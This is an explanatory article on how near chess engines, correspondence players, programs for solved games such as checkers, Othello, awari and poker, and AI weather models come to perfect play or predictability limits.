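Even the last two rows overstate how often players outplayed their opponents. In the 32nd final, 17 of the 136 games had a winner, but the last-placed player lost 13 of those, which leaves four decisive games among everyone else. A poster in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of the 13 losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were equal, so the player may have lost for reasons unrelated to chess.

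The winner, Jon Edwards, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he took the title with two more wins than losses and that one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the 5th final with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards also ran his own favourite games from earlier decades through modern engines, which found serious errors in almost all of them.

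One of Edwards's games in the final shows how hard it has become to make progress. He manoeuvred for 37 moves to get his opponent to advance a pawn. He believed he could force the pawn forward again, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The rules let his opponent claim a draw after 50 such moves, so he tried something else, and the game ended in a draw.

The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins occurred because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died suddenly (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The ten players who won those games had drawn all their others, so they shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" (Tani, 2026). The federation hopes to start the next final in 2027 if it can find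 17 qualified players who want to take part.

Engines can also draw nearly every game when they have only minutes to play. In a November 2025 post, *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Uski reported two 100-game matches between Stockfish 17.1 and a newer development version, played without prepared openings. With 60 seconds a side plus 0.6 seconds per move, 98% of the games were draws. With twice as much time, all of them were. Uski declared chess solved, but another poster objected that nobody had come close to a serious attempt at solving it.

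A hundred draws are weaker evidence than they appear, because even if 3% of such games had a winner, about one 100-game match in twenty would still be all draws. As in Go, two versions of the same engine may also misjudge the same positions. The correspondence results are better evidence because players competing for a world title have years to look for positions that their opponents' engines misjudge.

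If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, the strongest engines seem to be very near the ceiling when they start from the normal position and have enough time. They may still be able to win more often against opponents who make mistakes.

### Openings that favour one side

Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop, has still kept improving. According to its release notes, version 17.1 gained up to 20 Elo points over version 17. Version 18, released in 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17, including any gain from 17.1. Version 19, released the same year, gained up to 44 points over version 18.

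The developers can measure such gains because they start most test games from unbalanced openings, which give White an advantage close to the border between a draw and a win. Each opening produces a pair of games in which the engines swap colours. If they are equally good, they should both win with White or both draw, and the pair ends 1–1. A better engine may win with White and then hold the draw with Black, which gives it the pair by 1.5 to 0.5. (Removing a piece from one side, as in odds games against people, also makes draws rarer.)

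Uski's *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025) reports a late 2025 test in which a development version of Stockfish played 2,451 game pairs against Stockfish 17. The development version won 773 pairs, about four times as many as the 183 it lost, and tied the other 1,495 (61%). Its lead was 42 Elo points.

The same improvement produces a much smaller rating gap when the games start from ordinary openings. The table combines results from a test by grandmaster Larry Kaufman (*Stockfish 16 vs Stockfish 15.1*, 2023) and from the Stockfish wiki page *Useful data*.

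| Match | Lead from near-balanced openings | Lead from unbalanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 v 15.1, 2 minutes a game | 11.5 | 45 |
| Stockfish 17 v 14, 10 seconds a game | 108 | 165 |
| Stockfish 17 v 14, 60 seconds a game | 72 | 164 |
| Stockfish 17 with 60 seconds v 14 with 8 minutes | 7 | 46 |

The newer engine's lead shrinks as both engines get more time if games start from near-balanced openings, but hardly changes if they start from unbalanced ones. The 7 points in the worked example come from the near-balanced openings in the last row. About 92% of those pairs were level, and Stockfish 17 won 2,169 of the rest and lost 722, despite having an eighth of its opponent's time.

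Two results on the wiki suggest that Stockfish is improving at more than the peculiar positions its developers test it on. The first uses normalised game-pair Elo, which leaves out level pairs. It is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, with 2–0 wins counting double. At 60 seconds a game, Stockfish 17 leads version 14 by 221 on this measure from unbalanced openings and by 205 from near-balanced ones, so the difference in skill is almost the same once level pairs are set aside.

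The second result measures the improvement in time. When Stockfish 17 has 10 seconds a game, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long to play equally well, with both kinds of opening. When Stockfish 17 has 60 seconds, Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as long. Stockfish 17 is therefore much better at chess, even if it wins few extra games.

Stefan Pohl, who compiles unbalanced openings, checked whether these openings distort the order of engines in his rating list. He ranked the engines using only the games they played with White and found almost the same order. Only engines that were already very close changed places.

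A drawback of unbalanced openings is that some are so lopsided that White wins both games. In the 2023 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, by 27 wins to 23 with 50 draws. *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023) shows that Stockfish won only nine of the 50 pairs and Leela five. Most of the decisive games were in pairs where White won both times, so they reflect lopsided openings more than engine mistakes. A poster in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* matched two copies of Stockfish, one with twice the search of the other, and concluded that about a quarter of the 500 openings were too lopsided for the extra search to win the pair.

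Versions 18 and 19 therefore probably do play better chess, which should help whenever a position is difficult but would rarely change the result of a slow game from the normal starting position. Kaufman expected the 11.5 points in his test to shrink much further with more processors or more time, as the share of draws approached 100%. He added that Elo gains are now meaningful only when reported with the test conditions.

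### Regan's rating for perfect play

Regan estimated in 2017 that perfect play would have a rating no higher than 3,500 to 3,600. Carlsen's peak, for comparison, was below 2,900. Regan plotted the ratings of groups of players against the size of their errors, and the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² above 0.995 (1 would be a perfect fit). He then extended the line to zero error and read off the rating there.

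Regan also gives an intuitive argument, which assumes that a champion engine of 2017, with a little randomness added so that nobody could prepare for it, would score at least 10% to 15% against any opponent. By the Elo formula, the opponent could then be at most about 300 to 380 points stronger. TCEC rated the best version of Stockfish at 3,226 at the time, so the limit on any opponent's rating would be between about 3,530 and 3,610. Regan describes the assumption as drawing two or three games in every twenty, but that would be a score of only 5% to 7.5%, which would put the limit nearer 3,700.

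Some current ratings are above his limit. In March 2026, the Computer Chess Index (2026) rated Stockfish 15.1 at 3,611 at the slowest of three speeds, and a later version at 3,621. However, rating lists use different scales. In 2017, TCEC rated Stockfish at 3,226, while another list put a version of it above 3,400. Regan considered TCEC's figures closer to the scale for human players.

A rough conversion is possible because the 2026 list includes old versions. It rates Stockfish 8 and 9, the releases before and after Regan's article, at 3,309 and 3,397, which are 83 and 171 points above TCEC's rating of the version in between. Subtracting these differences from 3,621 gives about 3,450 to 3,540, close to Regan's limit but not clearly past it. The conversion ignores differences in hardware and speed, so it could easily be off by a hundred points.

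Regan's estimate has held up reasonably well, but it depends on the straight line continuing beyond the players in the data. As in Go, eliminating the last small mistakes may add more Elo than the line implies. A perfect player's rating would also depend on the openings used to test it. Starting from near-balanced openings, it would draw nearly every slow game against Stockfish 19 and end up with almost the same rating. Unbalanced openings would probably show a larger gap.

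### What more search buys

Engines improve when they examine more positions before each move, but each increase helps less than the last. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured this with a small AlphaZero-style engine trained from scratch in two and a half days, for $43 in computer rental. The engine played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which was set to fixed amounts of search with known ratings.

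| Searches per move | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, so the difference between the last two gains could be chance, but the drop from 469 is too large for that. Braun also ran every test against a second setting of Stockfish, and the pattern was the same, with gains of 495, 245 and 179 for the three tenfold increases. The larger searches examined up to 16 lines in parallel, which is faster but can make the search less accurate, so part of the decline may come from the set-up.

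The curve flattens well below the best possible chess. Longer training had almost stopped helping Braun's engine when it was still roughly 400 points short of the top of the Stockfish 13 scale. He expects large further gains to require changes such as a bigger network or deeper search during training, so these diminishing returns mostly reflect the limits of one small network.

Stockfish's own tests show a similar decline. In an older match on the project's wiki, a copy with eight minutes a game played one with a single minute. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a lead of 218 Elo points. Two linked matches suggest that the same eightfold advantage was worth about 390 points when the faster copy had only ten seconds.

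Newer versions also gain less from extra time. At five seconds a game, Stockfish 7 gained about 38 points from 20% more time and Stockfish 15 gained about 25, even from unbalanced openings. These diminishing returns help explain why Stockfish 14 needs such a large multiple of version 17's time to match it in longer games.

### Endgames with known answers

Endgame tablebases allow a direct comparison between engines and perfect play. They now list the correct result and best moves for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

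*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used endgame tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero on every non-trivial position with three or four pieces. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so winning slowly was not penalized. The paper tested a strong network both on its own and with a search of 400 simulations, each of which follows one line of play and evaluates the position it reaches.

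With search, Leela made no mistakes in the three-piece endings. In about 20.6 million four-piece positions, the network alone made 47,581 mistakes, or one in 430. Search reduced the total to 714, about one in 29,000. More than half of the remaining mistakes were in endings where each side had a king and one pawn. In endings with a king and rook on each side, search removed every mistake.

Deeper search usually corrected the remaining errors, but sometimes only after thousands of simulations. In one position, the network on its own preferred the winning pawn move. Searches of up to 1,600 simulations switched to a king move that only drew, and Leela did not settle on the pawn move until about 2,700. In another, both the network and the search chose a drawing king move, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win. These error rates are probably much higher than in serious play,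 because 400 simulations is a tiny search for a tournament engine. But the positions had only four pieces, and larger endings can be far harder. Regan notes that some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves and that no engine could find many of them without the tables. In a real game, the 50-move rule would turn some of these wins into draws.

In later tests reported on the wiki, letting Stockfish consult the six-piece tables during fast games added about 15 Elo points for versions 6 to 11. The gain fell to 7 with version 12, which introduced a neural network for judging positions, and to 2.7 ± 1.4 by version 15. Stockfish 15 may still misplay many six-piece positions, but those mistakes rarely change the result against an equally strong engine.

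## Games whose perfect play is known

Chess tablebases cover only the end of the game. For several simpler games, researchers have worked out the result of perfect play from the first move, so we can check how far strong players were from the ceiling.

### Degrees of solving

*Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) lists three degrees of solving a game, which the computer scientist Victor Allis defined in 1994. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play from the starting position, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if we also know a strategy that a computer can follow in a reasonable time to achieve that result from the starting position. It is strongly solved if we know such a strategy for every position, as in noughts and crosses.

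In the game Chomp, the first player can always win on any board with more than one square, but the proof doesn't identify the winning moves. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. Suppose the first player starts by taking only the bottom-right square. If this is not a winning move, the second player must have a winning reply. But that reply, played first, would also have removed the bottom-right square, so the first player could have opened with it, reached the same position and won.

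If a game is a draw under perfect play, a program that follows a weak solution never loses, but it may fail to win after its opponent blunders.

### How the checkers proof works

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers, or draughts, is a draw when both sides play perfectly, as grandmasters had expected for decades. The game is now weakly solved.

Proving that a game is a draw requires one strategy that keeps the first player from losing and another that keeps the second player from losing. Each strategy must answer every move the opponent might make, but it needs only one good move per turn for its own player, which greatly reduces the work. If there were always eight legal moves and a game lasted 20 turns, there would be 8^20, or about 10^18, possible games. Fixing one side's moves reduces the number to 8^10, or about a billion.

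The other half of the method works backward from the end of the game. A program first lists all positions with one piece left, which are wins for whoever owns the piece. It then adds pieces one at a time. The player to move wins if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and loses if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. The remaining positions are draws. Schaeffer and his team did this for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. The forward search could then stop when it reached one of these positions, which usually happens quickly because captures are compulsory. It examined roughly 10^14 of the game's approximately 5 × 10^20 positions.

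The first few moves show how the results combine. Black can open by moving a piece from square 9 to square 13. White has seven sensible replies. One leads to a proven draw, so Black cannot force a win after this opening. The other six give Black at least a draw, so White cannot force a win either, and the opening is a draw. The team then only had to show that Black's six other first moves don't win. In total, the proof needed results for 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings.

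The project began in 1989 and stopped in 1996, when the remaining work still looked too hard. Computing the positions with up to eight pieces had taken seven years. When the team started again in 2001, the same calculation took a month.

### Marion Tinsley and Chinook

The best human checkers player was probably Marion Tinsley, an American mathematics professor. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counts seven losses in thousands of games between 1950 and Tinsley's death in 1995. Two of the seven were against Chinook, the program Schaeffer's team built, in a 1992 match that Tinsley won by four games to two, with 33 draws. Their 1994 rematch had produced six draws when Tinsley withdrew because of illness.

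Tinsley's record against people made him look closer to perfect than he was. He lost two of his 39 games against Chinook, but only five of all his other games since 1950. His age might explain this, since he was 65 by then, but knowledgeable players thought he was as good as ever. A more likely reason is that most people had played him for a draw, whereas Chinook took risks to win.

There seems to be no published count of either player's errors, but losses give a minimum, because losing from a drawn position takes at least one losing move. If a game lasts about 35 moves a side, Tinsley made at least one losing move in about 700 in the 1992 match. By 1996, according to Schaeffer and Lake, Chinook had lost only one of its last 242 games against the strongest players and had drawn another from a lost position. That is at least one losing move in about 4,200. The true rates are higher if opponents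 missed chances. The estimates also assume that the games began from drawn positions. They probably did, but this is not certain, because tournament players choose the first three moves by lot and the proof did not need to settle every such opening.

In a game in 1990, Schaeffer had just played Chinook's tenth move when Tinsley said "You're going to regret that". Chinook was searching about 20 moves ahead and calculated that it had an advantage. It lost, and would have needed to search about 60 moves ahead to find the reason. With larger databases, the team later proved that the tenth move loses and that another would have drawn.

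More search might not have helped much. *Perfection in checkers* (O'Connor, 2003) reports that Chinook played better when it searched 19 moves ahead than when it searched 21 or 23. The report is second-hand, though, and a few lucky wins could produce such a difference when nearly every game is a draw.

Experts' published analysis of checkers was mostly right about the main lines. Schaeffer and colleagues compared it with their proof and found only unimportant errors. There were more mistakes outside the main lines. Chinook's checks of its opening library led to hundreds of corrections to the checkers literature and refuted some major lines. The Checker Maven, a checkers website, describes how a ten-piece database changed the verdict on a game between Tinsley and Walter Hellman, including which move had lost it.

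The 2007 proof showed that neither Tinsley nor Chinook could have forced a win from the normal starting position against perfect defence. In that sense the best players had reached the ceiling in most of their games, and could improve only by avoiding their rare mistakes. The proof did not settle which of the two was better in 1994.

### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any opposing discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of their own. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Takizawa (2023) proved in *Othello is Solved* that perfect play in this game also leads to a draw, again as experts had predicted. Othello has about 10^28 possible positions, far more than checkers.

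Takizawa used an existing program, Edax, to predict the results and then to prove them. There are about three million distinct positions after ten moves in which the player to move has a legal move. Edax evaluated each for ten seconds, and the close ones for longer. Takizawa then picked 2,587 of these positions whose predicted results, if all correct, would make the starting position a draw. To check the predictions, he searched from these positions to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which a modified version of Edax solved exactly. The work would have taken a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years.

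All 2,587 predictions were correct, which is strong evidence that a leading program can judge who is winning early in the game. It is weaker evidence about how well Edax plays, because a player has to find a good move every turn and the predictions only had to get the result right. Takizawa did not measure how often Edax would make a mistake in a real game. He suspects that its quick evaluations contain large systematic errors in positions that rarely arise in play. Some positions that looked completely one-sided took a long time to solve, and he warns against treating such positions as settled without a proof.

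### Awari programs that seemed almost perfect

Awari is a traditional African game in which players move stones around two rows of six pits and try to capture more than half of the 48 stones. In *Awari is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) strongly solved the game by working backward through all 889 billion positions, which took 51 hours on 144 processors. They found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

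They then checked eight games between two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, from the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, though people had expected both to play almost perfectly. Some of the mistakes were in their prepared openings, as early as the third move. In the last game Marvin made 13 wrong moves and still won.

These percentages use a strict standard, because Romein and Bal counted a move as wrong if it led to even one fewer captured stone than the best move. Their annotated games contain 60 wrong moves. By their scores, only 30 of those changed the result under perfect play, and the other 30 changed only the margin of a win or loss. If only the result matters, the two programs chose correctly about 92% of the time. Their share of correct moves would have been higher over complete games, but these games stopped once 34 or fewer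 stones were left, since both programs had databases for the rest.

Romein and Bal estimate that either program would lose to their database by about 27 stones to 21. The margin is modest, but a perfect opponent would presumably win nearly every time. The programs looked much better against each other because they often failed to exploit each other's mistakes. Five of their eight games were draws. Two of the draws were played perfectly, but the other three contained 16 wrong moves, 13 of which changed the theoretical result.

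### Connect Four and Chomp

In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and try to get four in a row. Allis solved the game in 1988, showing that the first player wins with perfect play. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on the game and compared their moves with an exact solver's. In 60 games of self-play, 78.5% of the moves were among the solver's best, and every game contained at least one mistake.

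The second result sounds worse than it is, because the games averaged 36 moves. If errors were independent, players who chose correctly on 95% of moves would complete only 16% of such games without a mistake.

The programs also had little training. Each learned from 14,000 games (20 rounds of 700), and Kong's team trained only three copies. The first mistake usually came on the first or second move. Kong's team calls the programs' play strong but reports no matches against people or other programs, and a program that cannot find the right opening move is unlikely to be superhuman. A version trained for longer might do far better.

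As in awari, the standard was strict. The solver picks quick wins and slow defeats, so a slower winning move counts as a miss. The paper prints one game in full, and 8 of its 39 moves are misses. Three changed only the game's length and five changed the result, so the match rate was 79%, but 87% of the moves kept the best available result. However, many late moves were easy, because several choices were equally good or only one was legal. In 56 positions reached by random moves, the programs matched the solver only 59% of the time.

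Chomp was harder for them. On boards of 9 by 10 and 10 by 11 squares, the programs matched the solver in 61% and 47% of the positions where a winning move existed. Kong and colleagues then trained a version that also learned from the solver's best moves. It played 60 games from the usual start on the larger board without a mistake, but found a winning move in only 29 of 35 random positions on the same board. In Connect Four, learning from the solver raised the match rate to 85%, but the program still played no perfect games.

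### Poker and exploitability

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so there is often no single best move. A player who always bets with good cards and never with bad ones soon becomes predictable. Perfect play means choosing between actions at random with the right probabilities, so that no opponent can profit from knowing the strategy.

Exploitability is how much worse a strategy does, on average, than perfect play when each faces the opponent best suited to beating it. In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play is to choose each option a third of the time, which breaks even. If someone instead plays rock half the time and the others a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the strategy's exploitability is a quarter of a point per game. Against someone who chooses at random, the strategy still breaks even, so the flaw does not show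 up in the results.

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presents a near-perfect strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The program, Cepheus, found it by playing against itself and repeatedly shifting towards actions that would have done better in hindsight, which took 68.5 days on about 4,800 processor cores. Against the best possible counter-strategy, Cepheus would lose an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is a compulsory bet used as the unit of stakes.

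The researchers call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player. Someone who played 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million games. The result of one game has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of about 5/√61,000,000, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. An edge would have to be 1.64 times that, about 1.05 thousandths, to be detected at the usual 95% confidence level.

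The extended 2017 version by Bowling, Burch and colleagues compares Cepheus with earlier programs from the same university. Both columns are in thousandths of a big blind per game.

| Program | Average loss to Cepheus | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 267 |
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |
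| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37 |

Polaris had narrowly beaten professional players in 2008. It lost only about 22 thousandths a game to Cepheus, but an ideal opponent could have won more than ten times as much from it. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did slightly better than its predecessor against Cepheus but was much more exploitable. Even the losses to Cepheus are hard to measure, because after an ordinary match of 100,000 games, luck leaves a margin of error of 31 thousandths, larger than any loss in the table.

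The gap was much wider in no-limit poker, where players can bet any amount they have. The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested two of them and two older programs against an opponent that knew their strategies but looked only one action ahead. This opponent won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each program, while a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. The less exploitable of the two 2016 programs had finished behind the other in the competition. Real opponents don't know a program's exact strategy, so such losses would be rare in practice, and later programs may have fewer weaknesses.

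### How well reputation and results predicted the distance

Experts correctly expected perfect play to end in a draw in checkers, Othello and awari, and poker players were right that the dealer has an advantage. Experts were much less reliable at judging how well particular programs played, as awari shows.

Match results were better at predicting which players were closer to perfect play than how close they were. Newer poker programs were mostly both stronger and less exploitable, but nobody could have calculated from their matches how far they still were from perfect play. Win rates were least informative between similar players, since each could miss the other's mistakes. They were more informative when an opponent searched for errors, as Chinook did against Tinsley.

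This affects how much one can conclude from the draws in top-level chess, where no proof is available. Drawn games could contain many mistakes that cancel out. But the awari programs, which made frequent mistakes, also produced three decisive games out of eight. If correspondence chess players made result-changing mistakes at anything like that rate, some of them should have lost games on the board in the last two world championship finals, and none did.

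## Weather forecasting: a limit set by chaos

Chess and Go players can see the whole position, but weather forecasters have measurements of only part of the atmosphere, from stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites. They have to estimate the rest, so every forecast starts from a slightly wrong estimate of current conditions.

These errors grow. Suppose the starting picture has slightly too little moisture over one region, and a thunderstorm forms there in reality but not in the forecast. The real storm changes the winds around it, and those winds alter the path of the next weather system. After a few weeks, the forecast may look no more like the real weather than a random day from the same season. Scientists call a system chaotic if small differences grow in this way. The growth happens in the atmosphere itself, so it limits every forecasting method, whether a person with a map, a physics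 simulation or a neural network. It produces an irreducible error that rises with each additional day of the forecast.

### What a better measurement buys

Suppose errors double every T days and the initial error is e. Then

error after t days = e × 2^(t/T)

If a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches E, it lasts for

T × log₂(E/e) days

Halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by the time it takes errors to double, however good the measurements already were. If errors double every two days and the initial error is 1/32 of what users can tolerate, the forecast is useful for 10 days. At 1/64 it is useful for 12 days, and at 1/128 for 14. A tenfold improvement in accuracy adds 3.3 doubling times, or less than a week.

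In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the atmosphere double faster than errors in large ones, so there is a finite limit to how far ahead forecasts can reach, however good the measurements become. If the doubling time were constant, good enough measurements could extend a forecast to any length.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that errors take 7 days to spread from features 1,000 km across to the largest weather patterns, 3.5 days to spread from 500 km to 1,000 km, 1.75 days from 250 km to 500 km, and so on. If measurements leave errors only in features of 1,000 km or less, the large patterns are predictable for 7 days. Reducing that size to 500 km extends the forecast to 10.5 days, and reducing it to 250 km extends the forecast to 12.25 days. Each further step adds half as much as the last, so the total never exceeds 14 days. Researchers call this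 the butterfly effect, although many people use the phrase for any kind of chaos.

Lorenz's argument depends on how the wind's energy is divided between large and small features. If the energy falls steeply enough as features get smaller, small errors no longer double faster than large ones, and the limit may disappear. His 1969 model also left out some important processes, as he later acknowledged, so it is more useful as an illustration of the idea than as an estimate of the limit.

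*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days.

### Estimates of the limit

The best-known modern estimate of this limit comes from *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). The midlatitudes are the regions between the tropics and the poles, where most people live. At the time, forecasts there from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) were useful for about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. Forecasters conventionally call a forecast useful if the departures it predicts from the seasonal normal, usually in a pressure pattern about 5.5 km up, have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual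 departures.

To find out how much longer forecasts could become, Zhang's team treated ECMWF's model as if it were the real atmosphere. For each of six start dates, three in winter and three in summer, they ran it ten times from starting states that differed by about as much as the uncertainty in current measurements, then ten more times with differences a tenth as large. After 10 to 12 days, the runs with the larger starting differences were as unlike each other as the weather on randomly chosen days. Reducing those differences tenfold delayed this to 14 to 15 days.

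The table compares the gains that Zhang and colleagues estimated with what a constant doubling time of two days would give.

| Reduction in initial error | Estimated gain | Gain if errors always doubled in two days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 day | 0.6 days |
| 50% | 2 days | 2 days |
| 90% | 3 to 5 days | 6.6 days |

The estimated gains level off because small errors grow faster. To describe this, the paper uses the equation

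dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

where ε is the squared error as a share of its maximum. The factor (1 − ε) stops the growth once the forecast is no better than a random day. The rate a describes error growth in large weather systems, and b describes errors that spread up from small ones, such as thunderstorms. While ε is small, the solution is

ε(t) + b/a = (ε₀ + b/a) × e^(at)

The forecast therefore behaves as if its initial error were always at least b/a. Once the real initial error, ε₀, is well below that level, reducing it further hardly helps. When Zhang's team put an initial error of one ten-billionth into the fitted equation, the forecast lasted only hours or minutes longer than with the error they had already tested.

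Smaller weather features can't be predicted as far ahead. Even with the reduced errors, the runs lost all agreement on features less than 200 km across within 3 days, and on those less than 1,000 km across within 10 days. The two-week limit therefore applies to large weather systems, and the limit for a thunderstorm is shorter.

The estimate's main weakness is that it measures the predictability of a model rather than of the atmosphere. A finer American model gave similar results in a single pair of runs, but both models could misrepresent the growth of small errors in the same way. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the method and the experiments, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) repeated that the gain would be at most five days. Other studies that Vonich and Hakim cite put the limit at about 17 days in the midlatitudes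 and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts removes some of the random error and can preserve some skill for about 23 days.

Zoltan Toth and Wei Zhang reached a far higher limit, about 129 days, without studying error growth. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* explains that they calculated how long sunlight takes to replace all the energy in the atmosphere. Because incoming sunlight varies randomly, they argue that no information about the starting state can survive a complete replacement. The figure is best understood as an upper bound. It doesn't show that enough information survives for a useful forecast after 100 days, or even after 20.

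### An extra day from AI

Physics-based models solve equations for the movement of air and heat. Most AI models instead use about forty years of reconstructed weather to learn how the atmosphere changes over 6 to 24 hours. They forecast further ahead by using each output as the next input. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts from Pangu-Weather, an AI model from 2023, were useful up to 9.3 days ahead by the 0.6 standard. That is close to the 10 days that physics-based forecasts had reached by 2019.

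The gains for hurricanes have been more striking. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) summarises a paper that the company published in Nature in August. For storms from 2023 and 2024, the company's model predicted path, strength and the extent of winds three days ahead as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead.

In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model's predictions of storms' paths beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by as much as 30% for forecasts five days ahead, according to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its predictions of storm strength were only about as accurate as the center's, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better. These figures probably come mostly from Pacific storms, because the first Atlantic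 hurricane didn't form until October.

That storm, Isaias, hit the western Florida Panhandle, as DeepMind's model had predicted from the start. Conventional models had initially pointed towards southeastern Louisiana (KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026)). A week before Isaias formed, DeepMind's model had also shown that a storm could develop, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

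Human forecasters may be closer to the model than the 30% suggests. The center deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because people planning an evacuation need to know whether a change is real. Lowry gives the example of Hurricane Lowell, which passed near Hawaii in September. DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predictions jumped around while the official forecast moved gradually in the right direction.

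One extra day of lead time is a large improvement by historical standards. Zhang and colleagues report that forecasts of hurricane paths had been gaining almost a day per decade, and midlatitude forecasts gained three days in thirty years. At that rate, gaining the remaining three to five days in the midlatitudes would take another thirty to fifty years. One day would be a fifth to a third of that remaining improvement.

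That comparison is rough, because DeepMind measured its gain on tropical storms a few days ahead, not on midlatitude weather at ten days. The extra day also came from a better model, without new instruments. Gaining a day from better measurements alone would require reducing the initial error by about 20%, according to the estimates in the table.

### Useful forecasts at 27 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, another AI model from Google DeepMind, which lets researchers calculate how a small change to any starting value would affect the forecast error. They repeatedly adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast followed the weather that had occurred, first over two days, then five, then longer periods.

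The researchers did this for 732 start times in 2020. The adjustments reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the start dates, they fitted the adjustments to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere, so they could plausibly be correcting real errors.

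Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this but argue that the forecasts still show what is possible, since no starting state should give a useful forecast at 27 days if small errors destroy all the information within two weeks.

However, a search with hindsight can find a match even when prediction is impossible. For example, about one in 33,000 starting values of a random-number generator will reproduce a given list of 15 coin tosses, so anyone who tries enough values will find one. The weather is much harder to match by luck, because GraphCast's starting data contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather. But the weather in one place is closely related to the weather nearby and a few hours later, so there are far fewer independent facts to match than numbers.

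A fairer test is how well the forecasts do after the period used to adjust them. When Vonich and Hakim adjusted forecasts to match only the first 14 days of weather, the forecasts remained better than ordinary ones until about day 30. But the adjustment had kept them close to the real weather until day 14, and their errors then grew about as fast as those of an ordinary forecast in its earlier days. The result is therefore similar to starting a good new forecast on day 14. The 27.5-day figure falls within the 32 days used for adjustment, so it doesn't measure how well the forecasts do after that period.

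Some of the improvement also came from compensating for errors in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its squared error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather can't use all of the adjusted data, which explains part of the difference. But in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the original starting state and adjusted GraphCast instead, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount.

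They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. This reduced the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, so at least some of the changes probably corrected real errors in the starting state.

Even if Vonich and Hakim are right about the atmosphere, such long forecasts would be extremely difficult in practice. In their tests, small errors in GraphCast's forecasts doubled about once a day. At that rate, extending a useful forecast from 10 days to 27.5 would require halving the initial error about 17 times, which means measurements more than 100,000 times as accurate.

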